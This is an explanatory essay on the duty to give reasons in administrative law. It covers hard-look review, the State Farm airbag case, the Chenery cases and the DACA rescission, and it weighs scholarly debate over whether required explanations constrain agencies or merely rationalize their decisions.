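# Duties to give reasons as a check on delegated power

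## What a duty to give reasons is, and the two views of what it does

A duty to give reasons is a rule that a decision is valid only if whoever made it states why. Such duties appear where one party, the principal, delegates a decision to another, the agent. Legislatures impose them on government departments, and courts impose them on ministers. In the United States, the duty on federal agencies has become so demanding that scholars have argued for about fifty years over whether it restrains the agencies or mainly teaches them to write good justifications.

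A principal usually delegates because the agent knows more, and the same gap in knowledge makes the agent hard to supervise. For example, the United States Congress wanted to limit lead in the air but was not equipped to choose the number, so the Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set a limit that protects public health with an adequate margin of safety. When the EPA did so in 1978, it based the limit on a blood level of 30 micrograms of lead per decilitre. It had no data that clearly distinguished that level from any other, as the law professor Mark Seidenfeld notes in *Demystifying Deossification* (1997), so it relied on expert judgment. The EPA was exercising delegated discretion, which is the authority to choose among several permitted options.

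Congress could have narrowed the choice instead, as it sometimes does. The Delaney Clause forbids cancer-causing additives however small the risk. In 1987 a federal appeals court held that the clause had no exception for trivial risks, even for a dye, Orange No. 17, with an estimated cancer risk of 1 in 19 billion. Sunstein (1989), in *On the Costs and Benefits of Aggressive Judicial Review of Agency Action*, gives the clause as an example of a law that could do far more harm than good, since manufacturers may replace a negligible carcinogen with something dangerous in another way. Checking the agent's results afterwards is no easier, because whoever checks them needs the knowledge that the principal lacked.

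A duty to give reasons seems to solve this problem because the agent still makes the decision but has to explain it. In American practice, a judge usually reviews the explanation, and the judge knows no more about lead than Congress did. According to Stephenson (2006), in *A Costly Signaling Theory of Hard Look Review*, judges lacked the training to rule on the merits of each policy, and striking down only the policies that no sane person would adopt would hardly have been a check, so they turned to judging the explanation.

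### The legal vocabulary and the sources of the duty

An agency is a government body with delegated authority over some field, such as pollution or car safety. A rule sets a general standard for the future and binds everyone it covers. An individual decision applies the law to one person or company, for instance by refusing a permit. Most rules go through "notice and comment". The agency publishes a proposal, takes written comments and then publishes the final rule with an explanation. Formal rulemaking, with witnesses and a trial-like hearing, is rare, and the length of the proceedings helps explain why. Open Casebook's *Rulemaking (APA Section 553)* describes one, over peanut butter, that took almost four months of hearings and produced a transcript of 7,736 pages.

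The record is the documents and evidence the agency had before it when it decided, and a reviewing court normally looks at nothing else. If the court finds the explanation inadequate, it can order a remand, which returns the matter to the agency for a new explanation or a new decision. The agency may give a new explanation without changing its decision, by issuing the same rule with a longer defence.

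Most of the American duty comes from three provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. Section 553(c) requires agencies to accompany rules with "a concise general statement of their basis and purpose". Section 555(e) covers many individual decisions. It requires an agency that denies a written request to briefly state its grounds, unless it is affirming an earlier denial or the denial explains itself. Section 706(2)(A) enforces the duty by requiring courts to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". Lawyers call this test arbitrary-and-capricious review.

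The word "reasons" appears in none of the three, and for two decades courts asked for very little. *Deconstructing Arbitrary and Capricious Review* (Virelli 2014) quotes another scholar's summary of the early practice, in which an agency could issue a rule without gathering evidence or explaining itself, few people sued, and those who did seldom won. In the 1960s and 1970s judges began to worry about capture, meaning that regulated industries had come to control their regulators, and they read the same words much more strictly. This stricter reading became known as hard-look review. Stephenson records that Judge Harold Leventhal, who coined the name, meant that the agency must take a hard look at the problem, but lawyers gradually came to mean that the court takes a hard look at the agency. By 1983, in the *State Farm* case on car safety, the Supreme Court was asking agencies for "a satisfactory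 explanation".

European Union law, as written, imposes a broader duty. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires legal acts to state the reasons for them, and it covers legislation as well as administrative decisions, whereas the American Act does not bind Congress. Mendes traces the requirement to the European Coal and Steel Community of the 1950s and attributes three functions to it: it lets citizens and member states see how the Union uses its powers, supports review by courts, and makes decision-makers regulate themselves. Mashaw (2012) compares the two systems and treats reason-giving as an important feature that they share.

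England has no general duty of this kind. Its judges have built a partial one case by case, and the leading case is *Doody* (1994). At the time, the Home Secretary set the minimum term that a prisoner with a mandatory life sentence would serve, after taking advice from judges. The House of Lords held that he could depart from the advice but had to tell the prisoner why. Even where no duty applies, a court may infer that a minister had no good reason for a decision if all the apparent reasons pointed the other way and he did not explain it. The Lords said this in *Padfield* (1968), according to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 6 Notes on key cases*.

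### Two meanings of post hoc rationalization

Lawyers and psychologists mean different faults by "post hoc rationalization". In law, it is a reason that the decider first offers after the decision, typically through counsel once somebody has sued. American courts disregard such reasons under the *Chenery* rule. In psychology, it is a defence constructed for a choice that had some other cause, whether or not the person offering it knows that.

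An agency can give a reason on time even if it constructed that reason after making its decision. Suppose an agency head settles on a rule in January to please a political ally, the staff spend the summer assembling a scientific case for it, and the agency publishes the rule and the case together in September. A late reason can also be genuine, as when an official acts on a worry about cost, leaves it out of the published statement, and truthfully mentions it later in court. A rule against late reasons would exclude the official's genuine reason but allow the agency's constructed one. When Stephenson reports the critics' charge that clever lawyers can supply "a satisfactory post hoc rationalization" for any decision, he means constructed reasons.

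### Better decisions, or better-dressed ones?

Sunstein argues that the prospect of judicial review improves what agencies do, mainly because it deters officials who expect a judge to examine their explanation from making lawless or irrational choices. He says that in some settings review also strengthens analysis inside the agency and makes staff more accountable to their superiors. He credits the courts with good results such as the regulation of the pesticide DDT and of airborne lead, and the rescue of a car-safety rule that the government had tried to scrap.

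Sunstein also rightly calls the evidence "largely anecdotal and far from systematic". Several of his examples, such as the protection of regions with clean air, depended at least as much on how judges read a statute as on the quality of anyone's reasons. "Improves" can also mean several things, and Sunstein separates four: compliance with statutes, economic efficiency, a looser set of social goals such as fairer distribution, and legitimacy. As the Delaney Clause shows, a court can increase compliance and reduce efficiency in the same ruling.

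Seidenfeld offers a more specific mechanism. At the EPA, a single "lead office" drafts each rule, and colleagues from other offices comment through a working group. These colleagues have little stake in the result, and the lead office has little reason to take time over their comments unless it will have to convince an outsider later.

Seidenfeld illustrates this with a rule on water pollution from corn mills that the EPA began work on in 1972, before most courts had adopted hard-look review. A contractor proposed limits on pollution averaged over one day and over thirty days, but had collected only long-term averages, which are little help in judging how much a mill's discharge varies from day to day. The project officer lacked the expertise to see the problem, and the lead office ignored the working group, which did see it. The EPA adopted nearly the same limits in 1974, and a court sent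 the rule back the next year for lack of support. Seidenfeld argues that if the drafters had expected such scrutiny, they would have taken the working group's objection seriously. He quotes William Pedersen, who wrote in 1975 that detailed judicial scrutiny gives officials who take care "a lever with which to move those who do not."

The political scientist Martin Shapiro took a much darker view in 1988. Because courts demand technical justifications, he wrote in a passage that Stephenson quotes, "agencies can lie; this is mostly what they do these days". On his account, agencies hire more lawyers, involve them more in producing decisions, and present guesses about the facts as data and analysis.

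The law professor McGarity (1992) writes in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* that agencies cannot know which points a litigant will raise, so they prepare answers to every contention that might impress a court, "no matter how ridiculous they may appear to agency staff". A document written that way is a poor guide to why the agency chose as it did. McGarity objects to what courts have added to the Act's basic model, not to explanation itself. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, he praised that model for letting affected people take part directly.

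The two camps can interpret the same case in opposite ways. When the EPA strengthened the record for its corn-mill rule, the court rejected the rule again. McGarity cites this as an example of judges overreaching. Seidenfeld prefers another detailed account, which concludes that the agency held to its position and never fixed the flaw that its own working group had found. He admits that nobody can be certain hard-look review would have fixed the original rule. Stephenson warns that the two poles are "something of a caricature", and the views do overlap. Seidenfeld accepts that agencies sometimes rationalize their decisions but thinks such cases are exceptional, and McGarity grants that review has benefits.

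### Three ways a duty could constrain

Part of the trouble is that "reasons constrain" covers several claims, and evidence against one may leave the others standing.

The simplest mechanism is that the duty rules out choices nobody can defend in public. An official who wants to help a friend's company cannot give that as the reason in a published statement, and must drop the favour if no respectable argument supports it. Seidenfeld makes this argument, citing the social theorist Jon Elster on how norms against openly pleading self-interest push outcomes towards some version of the public good. The mechanism would work even if every explanation were constructed rather than sincere, so long as some choices have no respectable argument behind them. Shapiro's claim that agencies can proclaim the rationality of "every choice they have made" amounts to denying that such choices exist.

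One kind of evidence that a duty to give reasons rules out some decisions would be cases where an agency dropped something it wanted because its staff could not write the justification. These cases are hard to find because an abandoned proposal often leaves no published trace, so published rules alone probably understate the effect. It would count against the claim if an agency reversed itself on the same record and had both versions upheld in court.

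A more ambitious claim is that having to explain a decision changes how the official thinks. But if she has already made up her mind when she starts writing, the duty can only produce arguments for a settled conclusion. The natural test is an experiment that randomly assigns some people to justify their choice, tells some of them before they choose and others only afterwards, and compares the choices. Better choices among those who knew in advance would support the claim. Worse choices, or the same choices with longer memos, would undercut it. An agency's thinking depends partly on who gets listened to, so the equivalent evidence would be that internal objections changed rules more often after hard-look review began than before. The corn-mill story is a single observation from before that review began.

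The duty might also work by giving the reviewer the information needed to tell good decisions from bad ones. Shapiro thinks this is hopeless in technical fields: "Courts cannot take a hard look at materials they cannot understand." The scholars divided along the usual line over an appeals court's 1991 decision to throw out an EPA ban on asbestos products. Sunstein approved of the court's approach because it stopped the agency from relying on unjustified assumptions, though he thought the judges had made some mistakes. McGarity thought the court had "almost certainly" reached the wrong result.

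A court's opinion alone cannot show whether the judges learned much about a rule from the agency's reasons. It would help to know whether the rules that courts reject turn out worse, on later evidence, than the rules they uphold, and whether different judges reach the same verdict on the same explanation. If verdicts depend on the judge's politics or on how polished the prose is, the court is learning very little from the content of the reasons. Stephenson argues that polish may still be informative, because an agency will spend heavily on an explanation only when it values the policy.

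A judge who finds a constructed reason sound has learned that the rule can be defended, which may be enough to let that rule stand. But a constructed reason leaves out the actual cause of the decision, which a principal needs to know to predict how the agent will choose next time.

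## How courts test an agency's reasons

The leading American case on what counts as an adequate explanation is about seat belts. In 1977 the Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to fit "passive restraints", devices that protect people in a crash without them having to do anything. Carmakers could choose between airbags and automatic seat belts, which stay fixed to the door and need no buckling. The order, Modified Standard 208, was to apply to large cars from the 1982 model year and to all cars by 1984. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which handles car safety for the department, estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year.

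In 1981, after a change of president, NHTSA cancelled the requirement. Justice White's opinion for the Supreme Court in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983) summarised the agency's explanation. NHTSA had expected carmakers to put airbags in 60% of new cars, but by 1981 they planned to put automatic belts in about 99%. Most of these belts would be easy to detach, and a detached belt would protect nobody until someone reconnected it. NHTSA decided that it could no longer predict a significant rise in belt use, and that the benefits were too doubtful to justify a cost of about $1 billion.

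This was a reasonable complaint about detachable belts, but it didn't apply to airbags. NHTSA could have kept the standard and stopped accepting detachable belts as a way to meet it. It had repeated that year that airbag technology was sound. Yet, as White wrote, "not one sentence of its rulemaking statement discusses the airbags-only option". The insurer State Farm and an insurers' association had sued, and all nine justices agreed that this omission made the cancellation arbitrary and capricious.

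### The four grounds in State Farm

White said that a court should not substitute its own judgment for the agency's, and that it should uphold even an unclear decision if it can follow the agency's path. But the agency has to show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". He then gave four grounds on which a court would normally find a rule arbitrary:

- the agency relied on factors that Congress did not want it to consider;
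- it ignored an important aspect of the problem altogether;
- its explanation contradicted the evidence it had;
- its explanation was so implausible that neither a difference in view nor expertise could account for it.

Lawyers now recite these as a checklist, but White did not go through them one by one. Most of the case concerned what NHTSA had ignored. He wrote that an agency need not discuss every possible alternative, but that airbags were different because they were already one of the two ways to meet the standard, and NHTSA itself had found them effective.

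NHTSA had also failed to consider separately a "continuous" belt, which spools out to let people leave the car but does not detach. It had grouped this belt with the ignition interlock, a device that stopped a car from starting until the occupants had buckled up. Drivers had hated the interlock so much that in 1974 Congress banned the government from requiring it. NHTSA feared the same reaction to the continuous belt, and that people would think it could trap them after a crash. But it had approved such a belt for General Motors in 1978, after concluding that people could get out easily. White said NHTSA could change its mind about the belt if it explained why.

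The agency's reasoning about the continuous belt is also the clearest example of an explanation that contradicted the evidence. A continuous belt does not stop anyone from driving, and White agreed with the lower court that everything in the record suggested the public would not react to the belt as it had to the interlock.

The evidence on detachable belts was less clear. In Volkswagen Rabbits, the usage rate was 34% for manual belts and 84% for automatic ones. NHTSA replied that these cars had interlocks and unusual buyers, so the figures might not hold nationwide. White left that judgment to NHTSA. He could have questioned it further, because he noted in his own footnotes that Chevrolet Chevettes sold in 1980 without an interlock still had a 70% usage rate for automatic belts, compared with 31% for manual ones.

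White objected that NHTSA had overlooked inertia. People have to fasten a manual belt on every trip, but an automatic belt keeps working until somebody detaches it. Between 20% and 50% of motorists already wore belts some of the time, and there was reason to think that many of them would leave an automatic belt attached. *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* (Pierce, 2026) describes the Court as rejecting a factual finding that was inconsistent with the record. That goes further than White, who wrote that "we do not upset the agency's view of the facts".

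The other two grounds, forbidden factors and implausibility, mattered little in this case. The Secretary of Transportation had reopened the rule because of the car industry's economic difficulties. Cost was a legitimate factor because the statute told NHTSA to consider whether a standard was reasonable and practicable, although one could argue that Congress did not set up a safety programme to rescue carmakers, and White reminded NHTSA that Congress had put safety first. Disputes over forbidden factors are disputes about what a statute means. Bolinder (2026) argues that courts must settle the legal questions, starting with whether Congress authorised the action at all, before they assess the agency's reasons. The implausibility ground was weak because it was perfectly believable that many drivers would detach their belts.

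The Court split five to four over detachable belts. Justice Rehnquist, writing for the minority, thought NHTSA's explanation was "by no means a model" but adequate. He added that NHTSA's new view seemed to be related to the election of a president from the other party, though the agency had not said so. He considered an election "a perfectly reasonable basis" for reassessing costs and benefits, as long as the agency stayed within the law.

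None of this obliged the government to require airbags. The Court sent the matter back for further consideration, and Rehnquist noted that NHTSA could still cancel the whole standard if it gave a rational explanation. (It did not. A later Department of Justice court filing describes a new passive-restraint rule that took effect in stages from September 1986.)

### How a lenient phrase became a close examination

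The forgiving early reading of "arbitrary" and "capricious" matched *Pacific States Box & Basket Co. v. White* (1935), the case in which the Supreme Court had most recently applied the test when Congress passed the Administrative Procedure Act. As Pierce explains, the Court did not require the agency to find facts, explain itself or point to evidence. The agency's lawyer only had to suggest a plausible justification that the agency might have had. Under that approach NHTSA would almost certainly have won, since a lawyer could easily have thought of an argument against airbags.

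*Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) concerned a highway that the Secretary of Transportation had approved through a park in Memphis. The governing statute protected parkland unless there was no feasible and prudent alternative, but the Secretary had not explained why he thought the alternatives failed. The Supreme Court told judges to ask whether an official had considered "the relevant factors" and whether he had made "a clear error of judgment". It said the inquiry into the facts should be searching, though the standard of review was narrow. Because judges now had to examine what the official had actually considered, hypothetical justifications were no longer enough.

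Gersen and Vermeule (2016) argue in *Thin Rationality Review* that the "relevant factors" must come from the statute. They reject the reading that judges may decide for themselves what is relevant, which would give judges a great deal of power. They added that where a statute was unclear, the agency could choose the factors, because courts at the time deferred to reasonable agency interpretations under the *Chevron* doctrine. The Supreme Court ended that deference in *Loper Bright* (2024), so this part of their argument for leniency no longer holds.

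Much of the rest came from Judge Leventhal's opinions on the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In *Greater Boston Television Corp. v. FCC* (1970), he wrote that an agency may change its view of the public interest but "must supply a reasoned analysis", a passage that White quoted in *State Farm*. In *Portland Cement* (1973), he required agencies to disclose the technical data behind a proposed rule early enough for the public to comment on them. In *Nova Scotia Food Products* (1977), another appeals court faulted an agency for leaving important comments unanswered.

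Each of these steps made the next one seem natural. If an agency has to consider the relevant evidence, outsiders need to see that evidence to tell whether it did. Once they have seen it, they will find faults, and an agency that ignores a serious fault has arguably failed to consider something important. But the Act requires only a "concise general statement" of a rule's basis and purpose. Brett Kavanaugh, then a D.C. Circuit judge, wrote in 2008 that *Portland Cement* "cannot be squared with the text" of the Act. Pierce points out that Kavanaugh, now on the Supreme Court, could apply the same reasoning to *State Farm*.

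### When an agency changes its policy

In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court held that not every change of policy needs a stronger justification than a new policy. Some readers had inferred such a requirement from White's statement that an agency cancelling a rule owed more explanation than one that had never acted. In *Fox*, the Federal Communications Commission had for years tolerated isolated swear words on television, and then decided that even one could break its indecency rules.

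Under *Fox*, an agency that changes its policy must show that it knows it is doing so and must have good reasons for the new policy. It need not persuade a court that these are better than the reasons for the old one. It owes a fuller explanation if the new policy rests on facts that contradict its earlier findings, or if people have seriously relied on the old policy.

NHTSA would probably still have lost on airbags under *Fox*, because it had given no reason at all. On detachable belts, *Fox* seems closer to Rehnquist's position than to White's. The new administration had openly changed policy and thought the likely benefits too small for the cost, which is roughly what *Fox* allows. But NHTSA had also revised its earlier prediction about safety, so White's majority could have said that the agency owed a fuller explanation.

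The Court returned to the subject in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025). Makers of flavoured e-cigarette liquids complained that the Food and Drug Administration had changed the evidence it wanted after they had applied for approval. The justices unanimously confirmed that agencies must acknowledge and explain changes of position. In The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Rule of Law and Reasoned Decision-Making* (2026), the law professor William Buzbee counts the case among those that uphold this duty. He is right about the doctrine, although the Court found that the agency had made no unlawful change.

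### How strict the test is now

Other recent rulings have been mixed. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024) the Supreme Court voted five to four to suspend an EPA plan that limited pollution drifting across state lines. The majority thought the EPA had probably failed to answer a concern about whether its limits would still make sense if some states dropped out of the plan. Buzbee describes the ruling as depending on a single, "arguably elliptical" comment. In *The "Zone of Reasonableness"* (2025), Bellefontaine, Kollmeyer and colleagues read *Ohio* and an appeals court ruling as signs of a trend towards closer scrutiny.

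A few months after they wrote in January 2025, the Court moved the other way. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned a proposed railway in Utah and the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects. Justice Kavanaugh called for a "course correction" and told lower courts to defer much more to agencies about how far such studies should go. Another law professor, Eric Claeys, thinks the same criticism applies to hard-look review in general (*Some Doubts About the Duty of Reasoned Decision-Making*, The Regulatory Review, 2026). The Court has not said so, and a ruling about how much an agency must study does not settle how well it must explain its decision.

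Lower courts can be very demanding. *Regulatory History and Judicial Review* (Phillips and Moffa, 2026) describes a 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule that required companies to disclose more about buying back their own shares. The SEC evaluated 183 comments, held 20 meetings and published 179 pages of justification and replies for about 30 pages of rules and forms. An appeals court still found the rule arbitrary. It held that the SEC had not responded properly to comments, done a proper cost-benefit analysis, or shown that improperly motivated buybacks were a real problem.

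In December 2025 a federal district court applied the test to President Trump's order halting new approvals of wind-energy projects. According to Claeys, the departments involved had no justification for the change except the president's directive. The court set the order aside. Rehnquist had argued that an election is a good reason for an agency to reassess the evidence, but the wind case suggests that, at least in that court, the agency must actually do so before changing its policy.

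Agencies win more often than one would expect from these cases. Gersen and Vermeule counted 64 Supreme Court rulings on arbitrariness from the term of *State Farm* onwards. Agencies lost only five on that ground alone, a success rate of 92%, and lost three more partly on that ground. Gersen and Vermeule conclude that *State Farm* is an outlier and suggest *Baltimore Gas*, from the same term, as a better guide. In that case, nuclear regulators had assumed, for licensing purposes, that permanently stored waste would have no significant environmental impact. The Supreme Court upheld the assumption and told judges to be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science".

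But win rates are weak evidence of how strict a court is, because agencies adjust to what they expect. Agencies that expect strict judges prepare careful explanations and win most of their cases, so they may lose no more often than agencies that expect lenient judges and take less care. Gersen and Vermeule acknowledge this problem, and also that government lawyers may bring only an agency's strongest cases to the Supreme Court. They are partly reassured by a review by David Zaring, which found that agencies won about 70% of the time whatever standard the court applied. But agencies adjusting to each standard could also produce a steady rate, so the finding should not reassure them much. Gersen and Vermeule's count also ends around 2015, well before *Ohio*.

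### Can it be rational to decide without full reasons?

Gersen and Vermeule also argue that courts should be lenient. They think a sensible agency often cannot, and should not try to, meet the simple ideal of comparing the options, picking the best one and explaining why it is best.

Part of the problem is uncertainty. Gathering more evidence takes time and money, and an agency may not know whether the evidence would be worth the delay. Sometimes it cannot even estimate the probabilities of the outcomes, so it has no factual basis for deciding whether to assume the worst or the best. *Thin Rationality Review* calls the result a "rationally arbitrary decision", meaning that the agency has good reason to choose something but not to prefer any particular option. The EPA's choice of a blood level for its 1978 lead standard is a fair example.

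The other part is tacit expertise. An experienced engineer may judge correctly that a design will fail without being able to explain why to a lawyer. Gersen and Vermeule say that some genuine reasons are impossible or too burdensome to convey to a generalist judge. They would therefore require only that an agency act on reasons of some kind, which could include what they call second-order reasons, such as "we had to decide by June and no further study would have settled it". A court would strike down a decision only if the agency could not justify it even as a response to the limits of its knowledge.

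The best reply to the argument from uncertainty is in *State Farm*. White accepted that an agency may cancel a rule because of serious uncertainty if the record supports this and the agency explains it. An agency that cannot choose between two numbers on the evidence can say so. Gersen and Vermeule say they would not object to hard-look review if judges accepted such explanations. This part of the disagreement is therefore mostly about whether judges do accept them, and the SEC's experience suggests that some do not. The argument from uncertainty does not undermine the decision in *State Farm* itself, because NHTSA never said that it lacked the time or evidence to consider airbags.

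Tacit expertise is harder for courts to test. Experts surely know things they can't fully put into words, and a court that insists on a full explanation will sometimes get a tidy one that omits what the expert relied on. But an official with a sound hunch and an official doing a favour for a friend can both say that their reasons are too technical to explain. A court that excused the first from explaining would often have to excuse the second, unless it had other evidence, such as the accuracy of the agency's past predictions.

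### Should the duty survive?

In *The Uncertain Future of Hard Look Review*, published by The Regulatory Review in January 2026, Pierce and three other law professors debated whether the Supreme Court should keep the doctrine. Pierce and Claeys disagree about almost everything else, but both think *State Farm* is hard to reconcile with the Act's text.

Pierce would keep it for practical reasons. He says presidents used to adjust their predecessors' policies but now try to reverse them. As evidence, he notes that the government's lawyers used to change position before the Supreme Court about once every two years, while a recent study found as many as 20 changes in a three-year period. He fears "horrible effects" on society and the economy if policy swings from one extreme to the other every four to eight years, so he wants courts to allow big reversals only when the government can support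 them with reasons and evidence. This would slow the swings only if some reversals are impossible to support. If a competent staff can write an adequate case for either policy, the swings will continue and agencies will have more paperwork.

Pierce also worries that presidents can avoid the duty to give reasons by acting directly instead of through agencies. By one count, 137 statutes give powers to the president personally, and the Supreme Court has held that the Administrative Procedure Act does not cover the president. Pierce wants courts to impose the duty on presidents too, but he admits that no statute does.

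Claeys wants the Court to overrule *State Farm* entirely. He doubts that policy changes do as much harm as Pierce thinks, and he has little sympathy for energy companies that knew the political risks. If Congress could not agree on a rule and left the choice open, he would let successive administrations experiment. He also thinks that voters become cynical when they elect a president to change a policy and a court stops him. He suspects that judges now do more damage by striking down reasonable policies they dislike than they prevent by catching arbitrary ones.

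Buzbee argues that the duty still stands and that courts should enforce it against an administration that is quickly dismantling agencies and rules. Robert Glicksman, in The Regulatory Review's *Substance, Procedure, Reasoned Decision-Making, and the President* (2026), would also keep the duty, but he wants courts to ask separately whether the agency followed the required procedure and whether its choice was arbitrary, two questions they tend to blur. Oydanich, in *Chief Justice Roberts's Hard Look Review* (2021), thinks the Chief Justice already draws a similar line, because he examines how an agency reasoned and leaves the choice of policy alone. Claeys's objections would carry less weight if all judges did the same.

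### The judges' own politics

Whether they manage it is partly an empirical question. Thomas Miles and Cass Sunstein tested it in *The Real World of Arbitrariness Review* (2008). They collected published appeals court rulings from 1996 to 2006 on decisions of the EPA and the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which handles disputes between employers and unions. They chose these agencies because their decisions are fairly easy to label liberal or conservative. Judges voted to uphold the agency 64% of the time.

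The judges' votes also followed their politics. Judges appointed by Democratic presidents were more likely to strike down conservative agency decisions than liberal ones, and Republican appointees did the reverse. The pattern was stronger when all three judges on a panel were appointed by presidents of the same party.

The study is less representative than its title suggests. Gersen and Vermeule note that 554 of the 653 cases came from the NLRB, which makes most of its policy by deciding individual disputes. In many of those cases, a court checks whether the evidence supports a finding, which is a different task from reviewing a long explanation for a national rule. In the EPA cases, which are closer to *State Farm*, judges voted against the agency only a little over a quarter of the time. Estimates vary a good deal with the sample, and Phillips and Moffa report a failure rate of about 45%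 in a set of challenged EPA rules from 1972 to 2022.

Even so, the political pattern casts serious doubt on the view that courts simply judge whether an agency's explanation holds up. A better explanation should help an agency in front of any judge. If the same explanation would pass with one panel and fail with another, the test does not constrain the judges very much. It does constrain them somewhat, since most votes favoured the agency, and politics mattered most where a judge could plausibly have gone either way.

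*State Farm* suggests that judges find it much easier to agree that a reason is missing than to agree on how strong a reason has to be. All nine justices agreed that NHTSA had to say something about airbags, but they divided over whether what it said about detachable belts was good enough. But judges can also disagree about which omissions matter, as they did in *Ohio*.

An agency usually writes its explanation before it knows which judges will read it, so it is safest to write for the least sympathetic panel it might draw. This adds to the defensive drafting that McGarity complained of.

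## Reasons given too late and reasons that are not the real ones

The *Chenery* rule stops an agency from adding better reasons for a decision after it learns which judges will review the decision. The rule is named after C. T. Chenery, a utility executive whose dispute with the SEC reached the Supreme Court twice.

### One order, two sets of reasons

Chenery and his fellow managers controlled the Federal Water Service Corporation, a holding company with water, gas and electricity subsidiaries in thirteen states. A 1935 statute required companies like it to reorganise on terms that the SEC considered fair. Lawson and Postell (2023), in *Against the Chenery II "Doctrine"*, explain that the SEC would accept only plans that gave nearly all of the new company to the preferred stockholders, who were owed years of dividends. The managers controlled the company through another class of stock, which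 stood to get nothing. So between 1937 and 1940, while the SEC considered a series of plans, they bought 12,407 preferred shares on the open market.

When the SEC approved a company's reorganisation in 1941, it let other investors convert their shares into stock in the new company but barred the managers from converting shares they had bought during the reorganisation. The managers had paid about $328,000 for shares that would have had a book value of about $1.16 million after the reorganisation, and they had to surrender them at cost plus 4% interest. The SEC conceded "honesty, full disclosure, and purchase at a fair price". Its stated reason was that courts had long forbidden trustees to trade in the property they look after, and that the same principle covered managers during a reorganisation.

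Justice Frankfurter, writing for a majority of four to three in the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), held that the SEC had misread the precedents. None of them stopped managers from buying their own company's shares merely because they were managers. The SEC's lawyers offered a better argument, that managers start a reorganisation and largely control its timing, so the fairness of any single purchase was irrelevant, and that the SEC knew this from long experience. Frankfurter refused to consider this argument because the SEC had not relied on it in its decision, though he did not say it was wrong. He wrote that a court must measure an agency's action "by what the Commission did, not by what it might have done".

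This rule is stricter than the one appeals courts apply to lower courts. An appeals court will normally uphold a lower court that reached the right result for the wrong reason, because sending the case back would waste time. Frankfurter explained that this works only when the appeals court can supply the right reason itself. Whether managers should be free to buy shares during a reorganisation was a policy question that Congress had given to the SEC. If judges upheld the order on a policy ground that the SEC had never adopted, they would be making the policy themselves. So the rule protects the agency's authority as well as limiting it. Kevin Stack, in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, points out that courts also regularly uphold Acts of Congress on grounds that Congress never gave, and argues that something more than distrust of agency lawyers must explain why courts treat agencies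 differently.

Justice Black dissented and thought the exercise pointless. The majority agreed that the SEC had the power to do what it had done, so the Supreme Court could only make it "use more words". But the SEC's stated reasons mattered to at least one justice. The SEC had not found that the managers used inside information. Lawson and Postell quote a letter in which Justice Jackson, who voted against the SEC, said he would have upheld the order if it had made that finding.

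Black's prediction came true. The appeals court records in *Chenery Corp. v. Securities & Exchange Commission* (1946) that the SEC received no new evidence before it reaffirmed its order in February 1945. This time the SEC reasoned that managers in a reorganisation have "a formidable battery of devices" for influencing share prices, that their interests conflict with those of other investors, and that nobody could realistically prove whether they had abused their position. It concluded that they should not profit even if they had acted in good faith. The lawyers had sketched much of this argument in 1942.

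The appeals court rejected the order again, but in 1947 the Supreme Court upheld it by five votes to two. Justice Murphy, who had joined Black's dissent in 1943, wrote the main opinion. He said that the earlier ruling had faulted only the SEC's reasons, so the SEC was free to reach the same result on better ones. In his dissent, Justice Jackson called judicial review "a hopeless formality" and mocked the majority for deferring to the SEC's accumulated experience of a problem that, by the majority's own account, it had never faced before.

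### What the 1943 decision achieved

The Court's first ruling did not save Chenery's shares, and it prolonged the dispute by four years. It probably did not change the SEC's thinking either. According to Lawson and Postell, SEC officials had met Chenery while he was still buying. They accepted that he had a legitimate reason, but told him they could not let insiders buy during a reorganisation because others in his position might be exploiting what they knew. That is close to the reason the SEC published in 1945, so the Court seems to have disregarded a genuine reason because the SEC had left it out of its original decision.

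The 1943 decision did make the SEC take responsibility for its choice. In 1941 it had claimed to be applying principles the courts had already settled. In 1945 it presented the order as its own judgment about a danger to investors. An objector can then argue that the judgment is unwise or ask Congress to overrule it.

The 1943 ruling was less useful to managers who wanted to know what the SEC would do next. A week before it, Frankfurter (1943) told the Chief Justice that "a totally different situation" would have arisen if the SEC had issued a general rule. He preferred only to hint at this in his opinion, so that the SEC would not take it as an invitation to issue one. The SEC never did. It said in 1945 that an inflexible rule might be unfair, for instance to managers who bought a few shares without the reorganisation in mind. Jackson complained that the SEC's reasons for punishing one manager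 and sparing another would "remain locked in its own breast".

The justices disagreed about whether the SEC had properly explained its decision in the case before it. Murphy thought its reasons left no doubt about the basis of the order. Frankfurter (1946) thought the SEC had discussed conflicts of interest in general and then decided Chenery's case as if it had nothing to do with them.

### Explaining an old decision or making a new one

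The *Chenery* cases left open how much an agency may add to its reasons after a court has found them inadequate. The Supreme Court answered this in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), a case about Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA). The Department of Homeland Security created this programme in 2012 to let certain unauthorised immigrants who had come to the United States as children apply for two years' protection from deportation. They could also get work permits. About 700,000 people used the programme, according to the decision.

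Constitutional Law Reporter (2020) recounts the decision to end DACA. In September 2017 the Attorney General told Elaine Duke, the acting Secretary of Homeland Security, that the programme was unlawful, and the next day she decided to terminate it. A federal judge in Washington found her explanation inadequate and gave the department 90 days to improve it. Duke's successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, responded in June 2018 with a memorandum that left the decision in place and added reasons of her own, including that the department should send a consistent message that it enforces immigration law.

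The Supreme Court set the termination aside by five votes to four, as SCOTUSblog's *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* records. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that an agency in this position can explain its original decision more fully, but only by expanding on the reasons it first gave. To rely on new reasons, it must make a new decision and follow any procedures that decision requires. Nielsen had left Duke's decision in place, and her policy arguments did not appear in Duke's memorandum, so the Court ignored them.

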